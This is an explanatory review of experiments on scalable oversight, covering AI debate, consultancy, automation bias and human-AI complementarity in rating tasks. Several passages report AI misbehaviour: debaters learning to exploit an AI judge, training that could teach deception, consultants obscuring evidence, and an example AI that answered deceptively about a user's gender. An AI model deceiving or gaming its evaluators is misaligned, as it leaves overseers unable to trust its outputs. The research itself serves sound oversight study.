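The threshold could be sharp because of how training works. If honest arguments beat the best dishonest ones in 55% of debates, a system trained only to win should learn to be honest, but the same training should teach it to deceive if honest arguments win only 45% of the time.

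Testing this properly would require debaters trained to win and judges of varying ability. Most experiments with human judges have used AI systems that were only instructed to argue, so they show whether debate helps people judge, but not what it would teach a model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training with an AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, though all four worked less well as the supervised AI grew stronger.

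### What human judges gained from debate

Early results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and others gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges made many of their errors in those consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

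In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others used weak AI models as judges and found that when debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the early benefit therefore seems to have come from debaters passing on information that the judge lacked.

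Newer experiments have tested whether debate can overcome a judge's existing beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges could question the AI systems, which had access to reference sources. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. Each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and about half started with a false belief about the topic.

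| Experiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies and consultancy did not. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges with mainstream views changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance. Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

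Carro and colleagues' gain of 16 percentage points looks larger, but their judges were right only 58% of the time after the debate, not much better than a coin toss. The percentages match 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and guessing would produce 53 or more about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. When judges answered a related question instead of the one debated, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. These results support debate as a way to correct some mistaken beliefs, but 58% accuracy is a weak signal to train a model on.

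### The choice of comparison

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If the consultant had argued for the truth 75% of the time and judges had responded the same way, they would have been right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than after debate. Judges who always believed the consultant would have been right 75% of the time.

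This calculation is rough, because a model that chooses its own answer would be wrong mainly on hard questions, and people might trust it more. But it shows why a consultant who is wrong half of the time is an easy baseline for other oversight methods to beat. A real evaluator usually deals with a model that has chosen its own answer and is right more often than not. Researchers call this setup open consultancy, and an oversight method is useful only if it does better than trusting such a model.

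### When people already know the model's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in this more realistic setting. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, talked to a chatbot for as long as they liked, then estimated it again. When asked the questions directly, the chatbot had got exactly three of each person's four right. Half of the participants also saw an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation.

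Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its answer every time. Seeing both arguments did not significantly improve final accuracy overall (73%, against 69% without them), but it did make people more accurate on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. This result matters most for oversight, but it came from an exploratory analysis with only one such question per person, so it needs repeating.

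The arguments also made people less deferential to the chatbot. After the average change, someone who started at 50% would give the chatbot's answer a probability of 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. The 74% figure is close to the chatbot's true accuracy. Even so, people who had not seen the arguments got slightly better Brier scores. Recchia and colleagues say this is because these people trusted a chatbot that was usually right. The same trust would hurt their scores more with a less accurate model.

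In 72 cases, participants reached the right answer although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot had given the right answer this time. In 40, participants had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to question a weak model, but it would fail against a model that had consistent false beliefs or could lie consistently.

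The study also tested participants' reasoning, which bears on whether developers should screen evaluators with such tests. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and with skill at judging logical arguments (0.15), but not significantly with a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Numeracy no longer predicted accuracy after controlling for other factors. With four questions per person, the scores are too noisy to rule out a stronger link, but they give little support to the very large differences that Alsagheer and colleagues reported.

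### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, over several weeks. Participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

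The list of suggested questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. In the first of two recruitment waves, people who had the list did significantly worse. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the result is stronger evidence about this particular list than about research guidance in general.

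More worryingly, people in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them than before. This also happened in the second wave, when people earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias and suggest that finding support for any one of GPT-4's claims may have made people more confident in its conclusion.

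An ideal reasoner can be misled on a single question, but over many questions her confidence in false answers should fall on average as she gathers evidence. The rise in confidence therefore suggests a rationality gap. It doesn't prove one, because only about 12 of the 48 answers were wrong, and the easily found web pages may also be misleading on those questions.

Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and overlook evidence against it, probably contributed too. Scores in the group that saw only GPT-4's answer had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If people had answered independently with a 74% chance of being right each time, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them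 did better than all 106 people in the main study. With only ten people this comparison is fragile, but it suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer moved everyone's scores closer to GPT-4's own, including those of some people who might have done better alone.

Recchia and colleagues warn that the same influence could undermine more sophisticated methods. An evaluator judging whether an advanced system is safe may already expect it to be competent, and may guess what it would say about itself even without seeing its answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the related danger that raters given a ready-made answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

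### An earlier success reconsidered

These results conflict with the more hopeful findings of a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others. Participants answered exam-style questions on many subjects and questions about long texts. People who talked to an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people working without it. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped.

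Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations were associated with worse results on the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second dataset from the same team, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. They found no such pattern on the reading questions.

They propose that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. A person and a chatbot can score higher this way than either would alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives her 55% on average. If the chatbot is right on 70% of the questions she doesn't know, together they score 82%. But if the chatbot also correctly answers every question she knows, it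 scores 82% without her.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more errors even if cross-examination helped. But the explanation fits the first of Recchia and colleagues' own studies, where participants knew little about the subjects and the advantage disappeared. It also fits a review they cite of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to succeed where people were better than the AI and to fail where the AI was better.

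### Help that removes useful corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues reported a much larger comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters judged, among other things, whether an AI had been deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and whether statements about different cultures were true. Three people judged each item without help, three others judged it with one kind of help, and another three judged it with a second kind. The most common answer in each committee of three counted as its verdict.

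In one kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table's figures for items the model got right are calculated from the study's other results.

| Committee accuracy, without and with help | Possible answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
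|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5%, 61.7% | 62.5%, 64.5% |
| Items the model got right | 76%, 84% | 78%, 89% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7%, 20.6% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

The averages in the top row hardly change because they combine two large, opposite effects. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. The committee gained 7.3 points on those items, which added 4.8 points to its overall accuracy, but lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which took away 5.6. With Gemini's help, the gains slightly outweigh the losses, so a developer looking only at the average would conclude that Gemini's help had improved oversight.

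A correct human verdict is most valuable when the model is wrong. Without help, the committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so always choosing the correct verdict when the two disagreed would give 78.0% accuracy. With Sonnet's help, the raters' verdicts became more like those of the model they were supposed to check, and that share fell to about 7%.

In one example, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group, and an AI picked one that assumed the user was male. The AI then said it had no information about the user's gender when asked. The dataset labels this as deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's help included that answer and a reason for it, but also suggested that the AI had been truthful. Two of the three people who saw this help chose "truthful".

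Offering alternatives was not enough to prevent deference. On the deception items, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one. This seems to conflict with Recchia and colleagues' first study, where seeing both arguments helped. One possible reason is that their chatbot wrote a full argument for each side, while Sonnet's short reasons could make its top answer obvious.

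### Why these comparisons are not causal

Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On the household-robot items, for instance, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, while 43 made the judgements with Gemini's help. It is also unclear how many raters looked things up online. Most of the instructions the team checked did not say whether this was allowed.

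Shi and colleagues also found and corrected two data-processing problems that could have distorted the results. On one dataset, the unaided committees initially had about seven members instead of three, which made unaided judgement look better than it was. On another, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided ratings because of how people had typed their answers, and this accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help there.

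Less able raters probably don't explain the main pattern, because they should have done worse on all items, not better on those the model got right. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because Shi and colleagues sorted the items by answers each model gave separately, which did not always match the advice raters saw. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters.

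### Why choosing between the two answers gained little

A developer could leave raters unaided and use a rule to decide whether to accept the rater's answer or the AI's on each item. Shi and colleagues evaluated such rules in 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of help and measure of confidence. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the more accurate of the two sources alone. The best rules for combining unaided committees with Sonnet raised accuracy on the test items from 67% to 68%, while perfect choices between the two would have given 79%.

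A rule for when to trust the person over the model must select items on which only the person is right, without selecting too many on which only the model is right. Across the whole collection, exactly one of the two was right on 28.2% of items. Always trusting Sonnet gives the right answer on 55% of those items, so a more complicated rule is useful only if it does better.

Confidence is too weak a guide to which answers are right. Sonnet gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The equivalent figure for agreement among the human raters was 64%, and chance would be 50%. Models can also be consistently wrong. In 39 cases where a robot should have refused an unsafe task, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the committee was right. One simple rule for choosing between them kept Sonnet's answer in all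 39 cases, because it favoured the model whenever the two sides seemed equally confident.

### People and models make different mistakes

On a more hopeful reading, Shi and colleagues' results suggest that unaided people catch errors that another AI would miss. Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same items. Their results had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and the human committee. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. An evaluator who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still correct errors that a second AI would not.

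Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, managed to use this difference. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several human raters was right 80.6% of the time. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used how often its verdicts agreed as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or less, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

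The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the cases. It may also be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result. But the result shows that a rule can work when a model's confidence is a good guide to where it fails. That condition is probably easier to meet on a single fact-checking task than across Shi and colleagues' eight varied datasets.

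Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the 280 difficult sentences. The only one that significantly improved overall accuracy was showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI reports, much like a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

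When the researchers collected more ratings with the evidence shown and again combined them with the AI's verdicts, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because many of the raters could already have done the task by then. In a still later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

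Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing her any advice, which their own trial did not do. A developer could then compare her answers before and after the advice, and count how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They recommend testing this on cases where the model is confident but wrong, because a rule like Jain and colleagues' would never send those to a person.
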